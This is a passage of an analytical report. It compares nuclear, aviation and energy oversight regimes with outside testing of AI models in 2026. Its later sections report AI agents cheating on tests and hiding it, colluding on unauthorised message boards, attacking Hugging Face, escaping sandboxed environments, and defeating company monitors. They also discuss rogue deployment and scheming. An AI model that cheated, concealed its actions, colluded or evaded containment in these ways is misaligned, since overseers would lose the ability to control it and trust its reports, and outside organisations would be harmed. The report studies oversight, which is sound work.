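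The formula ignores minimum useful depth, and of its omissions this one favours a broad review the most. It treats the first hour in an area as the most productive, but reviewers often need days to understand the equipment and find the right people. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, notes that the formula has definite drawbacks outside some military uses and gives a method for other patterns of detection. If the team needs one week in each area before it can find anything, and the other areas are at 0.2, two deep reviews find 0.67 weaknesses and an even spread finds 0.44, reversing the earlier result. The uneven spread falls from 0.86 to 0.52, because most of the 1.3 weeks in each minor area is spent on preparation. The even spread's chance of recognising the systemic weakness falls from 0.53 to 0.22, although two deep reviews still do worse, at 0.15.

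If preparation takes a week per area, the team can spend five weeks on each of the two named hazards and five on each of two other areas chosen at random. It will find 0.66 weaknesses on average, close to the 0.69 of the best plan, which covers both named hazards and one other area. Choosing at random also gives the company a reason to look after all eight unlisted areas, since each has a one-in-four chance of review. That reason may be weak, because a five-week review that loses its first week finds only 55% of weaknesses, so a company that neglects one of these areas has about a 14% chance of being caught. By Lazear's reasoning, the penalty would have to be more than seven times the cost of compliance to change the company's behaviour.

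## How do established regimes combine the two?

An overseer that returns to the same sites every year can check every area lightly, examine a few samples closely, and widen the review when the samples look bad. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial reactors, does this under written rules. The European Union's nuclear reviews, the international audits of aviation safety and the US Department of Energy's assessments of its own overseers also mix broad and narrow work. These regimes differ most in what prompts a wider review, and many of their known failures begin at that step.

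### From one fault to the whole plant

The NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000 to replace plant assessments that had a reputation for being inconsistent and subjective. Every plant receives baseline inspections covering seven "cornerstones" of safety, including preventing events that could upset the reactor, emergency preparedness, and physical security. At a typical site with two reactors, these inspections took about 2,012 hours a year before recent cuts, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Companies also report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

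The NRC gives each inspection finding and indicator a colour. Green means very low safety significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. The colours then place the plant in a column of an "action matrix", which determines how the NRC responds. These were the main rules in October 2024, as given in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, a manual for its staff:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC adds to baseline inspection |
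|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results | Nothing |
| 2 | One or two Whites in one of three broad areas (reactor safety, radiation safety, security) | Procedure 95001: a check of the company's analysis of what caused the problem |
| 3 | Three Whites in one area, or one Yellow | Procedure 95002: a check on causes the problems share, how far they extend, and whether safety culture contributed |
| 4 | One Red, several Yellows, two degraded cornerstones, or one that stays degraded for over five quarters while further problems arise | Procedure 95003: a diagnosis of each degraded area, with a safety-culture assessment |

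The inspectors for 95003 come mainly from other regions or headquarters, so few of them are judging their own earlier work. Under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022), they cover every main aspect of a degraded area, including design, equipment, procedures and human performance, but study only selected safety systems in depth. A senior regional official can extend the inspection to areas with no bad results if the plan records why. The NRC expects the company to commission an outside assessment of its safety culture, which the NRC evaluates in addition to doing its own. The NRC must also examine whether it responded in time in its earlier oversight.

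The NRC changed the process to address safety culture more fully in response to problems at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, the company running the plant found a football-sized cavity in the head of the reactor vessel, where boric acid had leaked from cracked nozzles and corroded the metal. According to the NRC, the company identified its own safety culture as a root cause and admitted that it had taken corrective actions that treated only symptoms. A closer inspection of the vessel head might have revealed the cavity sooner, but it would not have explained why the company had treated only symptoms.

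The columns are for serious problems, and the NRC has a separate rule for small ones. Inspectors label findings with an underlying cause. Under the 2024 manual, six findings with the same cause within a year make a "cross-cutting theme". So do 20 findings about human performance in general, or 12 about how the plant identifies and resolves problems. If a theme appears in three consecutive assessment letters, it becomes a "cross-cutting issue", which the NRC follows up. Inspectors at Boeing had no such threshold for deciding whether a repeated breach was isolated or systemic.

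### Pilgrim's six years

The Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, owned by Entergy, had so many unplanned shutdowns in 2013 that two of its indicators turned White. At that time, two Whites in one cornerstone were enough to put a plant in Column 3. After a 95002 inspection, the NRC reported in January 2015 that Entergy had not adequately evaluated the causes or corrected them in time. The indicators had already returned to Green, but the NRC kept the problem open by issuing two White findings in their place.

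A safety relief valve failed that month, and the NRC rated the problem White. By then, Pilgrim had been in Column 3 for more than five quarters, so one more White rating was enough to move it to Column 4. The NRC announced the move in September 2015.

The 95003 inspection had three phases. In January 2016 inspectors checked whether the plant could keep running while the inspection continued. In April they looked at how well the plant had been correcting problems since the previous August. Between November 2016 and January 2017 a team spent three weeks on site examining Entergy's recovery plan and the reasons for the plant's decline. Even this inspection was selective, because the inspectors concentrated on human performance, procedures and equipment, and relied on baseline inspections for design, configuration control and emergency response.

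The NRC took 20 months to diagnose Pilgrim's problems and published the results in May 2017. It said that the plant had improved too little to leave Column 4 and that problems with its safety culture persisted, according to 95 WXTK's *NRC Releases Supplemental Report on Pilgrim* (2017). That August, the NRC listed what Entergy had to do, including work on safety culture, site leadership and the quality of procedures, RadWaste Monitor reported. After five more team inspections, the NRC returned the plant to Column 1 in March 2019, 22 months after publishing the results. Entergy closed the plant less than three months later, on 31 May 2019. It had announced the closure, for commercial reasons, a month after Pilgrim entered Column 4.

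The NRC also reviewed its own record, as the procedure requires. In NRC's *Inspection Procedure 95003* (2018), the reviewers concluded that the agency had responded appropriately to the findings it had, but that some findings were missing. In 2013 inspectors had closed ten of Pilgrim's event reports without recording any failing by the company. After a limited check, the reviewers thought that inspectors could have recorded six findings. They wrote that fuller records might have led to a different response and would have given the region a better case for declaring a cross-cutting issue between 2011 and 2013. Inspectors knew that Pilgrim was poor at correcting problems and told their managers, but they did not consistently record this in their published reports, and a rule that counts findings depends on what inspectors record.

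The team leader for this review worked in the regional office whose oversight the team was examining. The team still criticised the office, but an outsider might have pressed harder on whether Pilgrim should have reached Column 4 sooner.

### Fewer hours and a higher bar

Congress asked the NRC in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and the president ordered it in 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC kept the seven cornerstones, all the subjects that inspectors examine, and at least two resident inspectors at each site. But its staff proposed cutting baseline inspection by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year, which they described as the largest change to the process since it began. Reactor safety would lose 30% of its hours and emergency preparedness 56%.

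The staff argued that plants had become safer. Events that the NRC classes as accident precursors had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and since 2020 reactors had shut down suddenly about half as often as in the first five years of the process. These numbers are good evidence of improvement because they depend less on inspectors' judgement than the number of findings does. However, baseline inspection fell by only about 7% over the same period, so the figures don't show how plants will do with much less inspection. The staff acknowledged that without large teams, inspectors might miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice the early signs of decline.

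In one proposal, NRC staff wanted resident inspectors to take over from the teams that inspect, every two years, how each plant identifies and corrects its problems. Over ten years, the NRC had made 972 findings under this procedure, of which 12 were White, and none of the 12 came from the team visits. The commissioners still kept the team, but their decision of 25 March, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), spaced its visits three years apart, removed two of its members and limited it to the company's corrective action programme. The Department of Energy's review of nine contractors suggests that keeping a specialist team for this work was sensible.

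The NRC's commissioners cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted to replace an average of 280 hours a year with one 175-hour inspection each year. The commissioners approved the 175-hour inspection but only once every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year. The agency's public summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, still gives the total reduction as 38%.

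Inspectors will also spend less time on corrosion from boric acid, the problem at Davis-Besse. The staff based this reduction on industry performance and a survey. The good results of recent years could mean that plants need less checking, or that they stayed careful because they expected to be checked. Security inspection will use about half its previous resources. According to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, inspectors should assess a plant's overall security activities instead of working through separate requirements.

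Resident inspectors will do more of the remaining work, helping regional teams and providing spare capacity for wider inspections. The NRC reported that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, although staffing had improved from previous years.

The NRC also changed the rules for widening a review, which could matter more than the lost hours. In January 2026, in a separate decision also called NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners agreed that several White findings together would no longer put a plant in Column 3. A White finding will not count towards the columns if the company discovered the problem itself, although inspectors will still follow it up. This exemption gives companies a reason to look for their own faults. The staff estimated that it would have applied to about 20% of White findings in the previous decade.

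The decision to stop adding up the Whites is harder to justify. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) argued that these problems are of low to moderate significance and that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating them since 2015. But keeping a rule that no plant triggers takes almost no effort. All of Pilgrim's bad results were White. They would have put the plant in Column 3, but not Column 4, under the 2024 manual, and apparently would have left it in Column 2 under the new rule. Nobody is required to assess safety culture at Column 2 plants. An NRC review team has recommended letting the agency do so when circumstances warrant it, which would restore part of what the new rule removes, but only where the agency chooses to make the assessment.

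The rule for small findings is changing too. Inspectors will sort findings into three broad causes instead of 23 narrow ones, which should reduce arguments over labels. But they will record fewer findings, because a problem will now count only if it had some actual impact, such as making safety equipment unavailable. The staff listed the effect on cross-cutting issues as one drawback of this change.

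An example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose a bad habit at one plant leads to an average of eight findings a year, arriving at random. The chance of at least six in a year, enough for a theme under the 2024 manual, is 81%. If inspectors record only half as many findings, the chance falls to 21%, although the habit is just as bad. The NRC could bring the chance back up to 76% by lowering the threshold to three. But if a sound plant averaged two findings a year from one cause under the old standard and one under the new, its chance of a false alarm would rise from 2% to 8%. The commissioners have told the staff to reconsider the thresholds, but no threshold can fully make up for the findings that inspectors no longer record.

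The staff intend to review the effects of the changes by December 2028, and the commissioners have said they may adjust inspections again if safety declines significantly.

### Europe's two timetables

In March 2011, two weeks after the Fukushima accident began, EU leaders called for "stress tests" of all the Union's nuclear power plants. Operators worked through a list of topics drawn up after the accident: how their plants would withstand earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, what would happen if they lost electricity or cooling, and how staff would manage a severe accident. Besides confirming that a plant met its design standard for floods, for example, operators had to estimate how much higher the water could rise before the plant lost essential safety functions. National regulators checked the operators' work, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports in 2012.

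The tests did not cover terrorism and sabotage, which governments discussed in a separate group because much of the information was secret. They also left out emergency plans for people living near the plants. They did not cover ageing equipment and fire protection as separate subjects, although problems with either could contribute to an accident without any flood or earthquake.

Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom, which amended the EU's nuclear safety law, made this one-off exercise a regular one. At least every six years, starting in 2017, the member states choose a technical topic, assess their own installations and review one another's results. Their first two topics were ageing management and fire protection, both of which the stress tests had neglected. At least every ten years, each country must also assess its whole legal framework and its regulator, and invite foreign experts to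 review them. This broader review resembles the one Japan received in 2007 and carries the same risk that visitors will accept a reassuring account of the regulator's independence.

A fixed timetable has an advantage over the NRC's columns because a country cannot put off a review by recording fewer problems. But it is slow. At the minimum pace of one topic every six years, covering ten technical topics would take 60 years. The two timetables are also only loosely connected. If several countries' reviews of ageing revealed that regulators had overlooked the same weakness, that would be a good reason to examine the regulators, but it would not by itself bring the ten-year review forward. An accident serious enough to require protective measures outside the plant does oblige a country to invite a review without undue delay, but that review comes too late to prevent the accident.

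### From three subjects to continuous monitoring

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, moved from narrow reviews to broad ones and then to a mix of the two. It audits governments, not airlines, to check whether they have the laws, staff and procedures to oversee aviation safety. A voluntary scheme in the 1990s had shown that many did not, so in 1999 ICAO began mandatory audits under its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme.

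ICAO's first audits covered three annexes to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. These annexes set standards for licensing personnel, operating aircraft and keeping aircraft airworthy. They were a reasonable place to start because unqualified pilots and badly maintained aircraft are obvious dangers. But a government can license pilots properly while neglecting air traffic control, airports or accident investigation, so from 2005 the audits covered all the safety-related annexes. ICAO organised them around eight elements that any system of oversight needs, including qualified staff and a way to resolve safety problems. This let auditors see whether a problem such as a shortage of inspectors affected several areas at once.

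Auditing every country on this scale took about six years. A country's results could be badly out of date by the end of the cycle, and auditors spent as much effort on countries that changed little as on those that were deteriorating. ICAO began phasing in continuous monitoring in 2011 and fully introduced it in 2013. Governments now report on their own compliance and corrections, and ICAO combines this with information from other organisations to decide which countries to visit. It can do a full audit or send a smaller mission to check whether a government has fixed particular problems.

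A single serious finding can trigger action without others accumulating first. ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" over one case in which a government lets an airline or other operator continue without meeting minimum requirements, if this creates an immediate risk. A single Red result has a similar effect at the NRC.

Continuous monitoring still relies heavily on what governments report about themselves. A country with too few inspectors may also lack the people to keep its reports accurate, so ICAO could learn the least about the countries it most needs to visit. A country's score is the share of applicable audit questions it has answered satisfactorily, so it does not directly measure how safely the country's airlines fly.

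### Assessing the overseers

The US Department of Energy has the least automatic of the four arrangements. Contractors run its nuclear sites, and since 2011 its directives have relied more on the contractors' own systems for finding and correcting problems. Federal field offices are supposed to check these systems, and the department's independent assessors check the field offices. *Targeted Assessment of Field Elements’ Oversight and Evaluations of Contractor Assurance System* (Probst, 2024) explained that nearly all the assessors' reviews had examined federal oversight to some extent, but only for a particular group or subject. The assessors had not evaluated whether the field offices' oversight was effective overall.

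In August 2022 the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board called on the department to improve staffing, proactive oversight, the handling of known safety problems, and how it judged the effectiveness of both its own oversight and the contractors' systems. The department replied in April 2023 that "existing oversight processes are adequate", though it accepted that it could strengthen them. It also noted that its assessors had found "significant and extensive noncompliances" in how its policies for managing safety issues were being carried out. If the contractors' systems had such serious faults, a field office that relied on them needed strong evidence of its own to show that its oversight was adequate.

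The department might also have lacked the staff to gather that evidence. In 2008, GAO criticised the department for leaving too much to overseers with a conflict of interest, and in 2024 it reported that the department's field offices had extensive shortages in safety-related posts.

The assessors planned a three-year series of site assessments, starting late in fiscal year 2025. They intended to examine each field office's staffing, planning, handling of safety problems and checks on the contractor's system, then report separately on the offices responsible for weapons, clean-up and science. They called this a targeted assessment. Like the review of nine contractors, it covers one function at many sites, so it should produce far fewer findings than the Tiger Teams did.

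They also planned to look at both the problems that a contractor's system had identified and the weaknesses that outsiders had found. Comparing the two would be a simple test of the contractor's system. If outsiders found 20 serious weaknesses at a site and the contractor had already listed 12 of them, this would suggest that the system catches about 60% of such weaknesses and that a field office relying on it alone would miss the other 40%. The true share caught would probably be lower if both tended to notice the most obvious problems.

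No rule required the department to begin this work after a set number of bad findings. The planned start was about three years after the safety board's staff published their criticism, and the final reports would take at least another three years.

### What should lead to a wider review?

All four regimes cover many subjects lightly and study fewer in depth. The NRC has the clearest rule for turning repeated findings into a wider review, and the Pilgrim plant shows that such a rule can work when managers might prefer to wait. In 2015 senior officials considered exempting the plant because the criteria were about to change, but they followed the rule after consulting the inspectors. Without the rule, the inspectors would have had to persuade those officials that three problems of low to moderate significance justified years of extra work.

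The rule would be safer with a backstop that did not depend on recorded findings. For example, the NRC could choose one or two plants at random each year and give them a shortened 95003 inspection, even if all their results were Green. This would test whether plants were in the right columns. If inspectors found as many deep-rooted problems in Column 1 as in Column 2, the colours would be a poor guide to which plants needed attention.

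This would take inspection time that the NRC is trying to save, but it would address a gap in the present design. When Pilgrim reached Column 4, the procedure required the NRC to examine its own record, which is how it discovered that inspectors had recorded too little there. At a plant where inspectors recorded even less, the count might never have risen high enough to trigger that check.

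## What did outside tests of AI models leave unexamined?

Until mid-2026, outside assessors saw much less of an AI developer than NRC inspectors see of a nuclear plant. They usually ran model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. Shortly before a release, they tested the nearly finished model for a specific danger, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking computers, working for long periods without supervision or deceiving people. This taught them about the model but little about how the company ran its own systems. Several failures in the summer of 2026 began in the developers' systems or the testers' systems.

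### Why testers looked at the finished model

A model's release is a natural time to ask for outside evidence because the developer has to make a decision by a particular date. Leading developers have safety frameworks, which are written policies on the severe risks they track and what they will do about them. Under these frameworks, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, the company usually tests whether a model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous capability, adds safeguards if it has, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside tests of the same model for the same danger can directly inform that judgement. The Forum also considered open-ended tests most valuable when the model was about to be released or already in use, because an unfinished version may behave in ways that users will never encounter.

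Outside testers could rarely have examined much more. The Frontier Model Forum said that few organisations could do this work and that few experts combined deep knowledge of a subject with skill in drawing out a model's abilities. It also advised developers to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", which is far less for a biology test than for an examination of the whole company.

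The broadest option the Forum described was a "holistic review", in which reviewers follow a developer's reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. But such a review covers only one model and relies on documents, which the Forum acknowledged describe intended designs and give limited insight into how safeguards perform under stress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the outside tests the company arranged for GPT-5, which covered long unsupervised work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other risks. Each testing group chose its own methods but had to reach a conclusion about a particular capability. Some received versions without the usual safeguards, so they could test abilities the model would normally refuse to use. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before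 it answers or acts.

OpenAI sometimes asked outsiders to review its methods instead. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them by retraining them. Few outsiders had the computing infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it itself and asked outside assessors to recommend improvements, some of which it adopted.

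Evaluators had their own reason to accept narrow terms, since developers did not have to let them in at all. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing group METR, said evaluators had to "stay on their good side", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some testers told Axios that they now had days to study a model instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. With so little time, a group trying to cover several dangers might have lost access just as it finished preparing to test for them.

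Outside tests had become routine by then. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists 16 assessments of deception, sabotage or related risks between August 2024 and July 2026, 12 of them for OpenAI. Many of the recent conclusions compare one model with others. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 9 July 2026, Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used as a baseline. A series of such findings can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last, a tester might reasonably call each one comparable to its predecessor, yet the risk would double in about eight releases.

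### What METR could conclude about one model

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do on their own, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final version, one with its guardrails off, and access to the chain of thought. METR tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

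Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the estimate of its time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating. METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, though the second figure is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

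It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it deserves less weight than an independent measurement would.

METR focused on Sol's capabilities and did less to test its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. It did see misbehaviour in its own tests and in incidents that OpenAI had shared, including cheating, concealment and attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that noticed and reported such obvious misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. But if later models showed less misbehaviour, they might just have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional test before release could not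 settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI also had to approve what METR published. Their informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, everything an unreleased model produces is confidential, so a tester who found something alarming before release could not warn the public without OpenAI's permission. METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

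### Four companies and one kind of risk

A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had taken a much broader approach, assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as organisations, independently of any product release. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, could escape their developers' control while working inside those companies. It called this outcome a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

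Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then considered whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. To assess means, it used six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). To assess motive, it studied incidents the companies had reported publicly or privately, along with cheating in its own tests. To assess opportunity, it examined the companies' monitoring. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also monitored the researcher's notes.

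METR concluded that agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very hard for a company to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. This is stronger evidence than a single release test could provide, because it covers both what the models could do and what the companies would have noticed.

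The assessment covered people, practices and monitoring as well as models, but only for one kind of risk. It did not cover how well the companies kept customers from misusing their products, for example. The Department of Energy's review of nine contractors was similarly broad but limited to one kind of risk.

METR disclosed the terms it had offered companies. A company could leave the pilot at any time without METR saying so, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Participants could remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned these redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It found that monitoring quality varied, but a company with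 poor monitors would have faced little public pressure to improve them.

In return, the companies accepted less control than usual. They had no right to approve the public report as a whole and saw a late draft only as a courtesy. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Failures inside the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as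 instructed, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Other failures happened while outside groups were testing models. OpenAI (2026) described two of them on 4 August. Irregular, a security company, had told models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular also reported related incidents in the same environment with other developers' models.

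The second case was at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but it did not tell them what else they were allowed to do online. In some runs, the agents used real outside services in ways UK AISI had not authorised. It counted 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. It noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

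Similarly, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and then entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Which review could have exposed the weakness?

The answers in this table are judgements about reviews that nobody carried out, made with the benefit of hindsight.

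| Incident | Test of a model before release | Review of test environments | Assessment of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Very unlikely to reveal it | Could have, if reviewers checked whether agents could communicate | Could have, if staff described earlier incidents |
| Accidental internet access at Irregular and in Anthropic's tests | Very unlikely | Very likely, with a simple connection check | Possible, if assessors also examined the company's testing partners |
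| Unauthorised use of the internet at UK AISI | Very unlikely | Could have, if reviewers read the agents' instructions | Very unlikely, because the environment belonged to a government body |

A test before release would have been unlikely to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which outsiders had tested. METR had noticed its tendency to cheat and conceal, but a coordinated attack by 700 agents also needed shared infrastructure and a very large number of agents running at once.

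The number of agents in a test affects what a tester can find. Suppose, hypothetically, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board for the others. A tester who runs 500 agents separately has a 5% chance of seeing this. A company that launches 30,000 has a 95% chance that at least one will start a board, and agents that would never have started one can then join. In July, more than 50 agents were using the main board within hours of its first message. A tester with a few days and a rate-limited connection could not have reproduced those conditions.

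A review of OpenAI's test environment would have had a better chance of exposing the problem, but OpenAI's own staff had just examined part of that environment. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system, and the company began a security investigation the next day. It paused several evaluations, dealt with a vulnerability and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. An outside reviewer who checked only the vulnerability would have reported it fixed. To expose the wider problem, the reviewer would have had to ask whether the agents were isolated from one another, and perhaps also what they would do with tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets could not be exploited in the intended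 way.

The Irregular case is the clearest argument for a narrow review, because trying to open an outside web page from within the test environment would probably have revealed the fault in minutes. The same check would have been useless at UK AISI, where the internet access was deliberate and the gap was in the instructions.

Even a careful review of test environments would soon be out of date. AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside them, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Chan similarly said in July that it was hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you". A reviewer's failure to find a way out would not prove that none exists.

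An assessment of OpenAI as an organisation might have exposed the weakness earliest. The company later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Several of its researchers knew the models tended to do this, so an assessor who interviewed them in June might have heard about it. The assessor would then have had reason to ask why the behaviour kept returning and who was responsible for stopping it.

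But an assessor might not have made much of the answer. METR had assessed OpenAI's monitoring as part of its spring report and had warned that the danger was growing. In June it knew of recent incidents at OpenAI and took the company's openness about them as a good sign. That inference was reasonable at the time, though the week's delay in July made it look much weaker. Being told that a company monitors its agents also doesn't show how well the monitors work. When METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring from inside, in a pilot that began on 21 July, they found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

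### The argument for looking earlier

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It gave three reasons for going beyond such tests. A model can do serious harm while the developer is using it internally, long before release. The risk often depends as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. And models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

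Apollo is right about the attack itself, but final tests did give some warning, since METR's tests of Sol detected the cheating. Nobody had the job of examining what thousands of agents prone to such cheating might do together.

Models' ability to recognise tests is a problem for nearly all model evaluations. Apollo Research (2026) explained in May that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested could behave well until its release. That month, Apollo also reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. The problem gets worse as models improve, and giving testers another week with the final version would not solve it.

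Apollo Research made its fullest case in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published a few days before the attack. The paper deals with "scheming", in which a model pursues goals its developers do not share and hides this from them. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection in its final form only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its developers understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier version might be clumsier or easier to understand, so signs of scheming could appear partway through training and then disappear while the underlying goal remained.

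It therefore proposes that outsiders assess the training itself. They could test intermediate versions of the model, inspect the data and exercises used to train it, and review the developer's decisions when something went wrong. Reviewing those decisions would raise the kind of question that nobody asked about Boeing's 50-page instruction. For example, a developer might notice worrying statements in a model's chain of thought and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it many times may teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Each correction would look successful on its own, so a reviewer would have to read the whole series to see a reason for concern.

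These assessments could run alongside training, so they would not have to delay a release. But they would require access to some of a company's most valuable secrets, and Apollo suggests starting with older training runs or small portions of data.

Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training, but says it is "very uncertain" about this. A model's scheming might be undetectable throughout training. Nobody has yet seen a clear case outside experiments, so there is no way to check whether assessments during training would find one. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in persuading developers to accept them.

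The summer's incidents only partly support this proposal. The agents at OpenAI tried to conceal some of what they did, but investigators could read their plans in the chain of thought, and the agents were trying to pass a test. This behavior is very different from that of a model with a stable secret goal. Assessors reviewing the training might have noticed the message boards in May, but their review would not have covered a badly configured network at Irregular.

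Testing more often is a less demanding alternative. UK AISI has suggested testing a model throughout its life, such as when it surpasses the best earlier models during training or when a developer connects it to new tools. This would help with models that change after release, but it would not help much with a research model unless the developer told the testers it existed.

Wider tests are also harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons when testing moves from one model to a whole system, and then to many agents working together. If agents cooperate to cheat in one run out of ten, a tester may be unable to tell whether the model, the instructions or the other agents caused it. That is a reason to repeat such tests, and perhaps to trust each one less,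 but without them the behaviour of groups of agents would go untested.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate on its premises for two days. Wijk and colleagues raised questions about the data and reported gaps in it, and OpenAI asked them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. The three investigators had at most 18 person-days on site, less than a third of what the IAEA's team had for Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007.

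The extra visits gave the investigators much more evidence. They began with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. From that selection they could learn how an attack worked, but not how many agents had stayed out of it. They ended with about 1,300 records, chosen mainly because the agents had used the message board, and estimated that these covered just over 90% of the agents' activity there. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could not question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

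The investigators would have needed to read about 72 records each per day to cover everything themselves in 18 person-days, and many of the records were millions of words long. Instead, they used AI agents for most of the analysis, all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several of the agents' errors and expected they had missed others. They also noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They thought that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no one could have done the work so quickly without AI.

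The scope was narrow too. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions about which models were involved, what they did and why. One question, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because the impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The agreement did not cover the earlier message boards in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how well its safeguards worked, or its plans to prevent a repetition. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report.

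Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. Their account of what the agents did is far more detailed than a release test could have produced, and OpenAI was not obliged to allow it.

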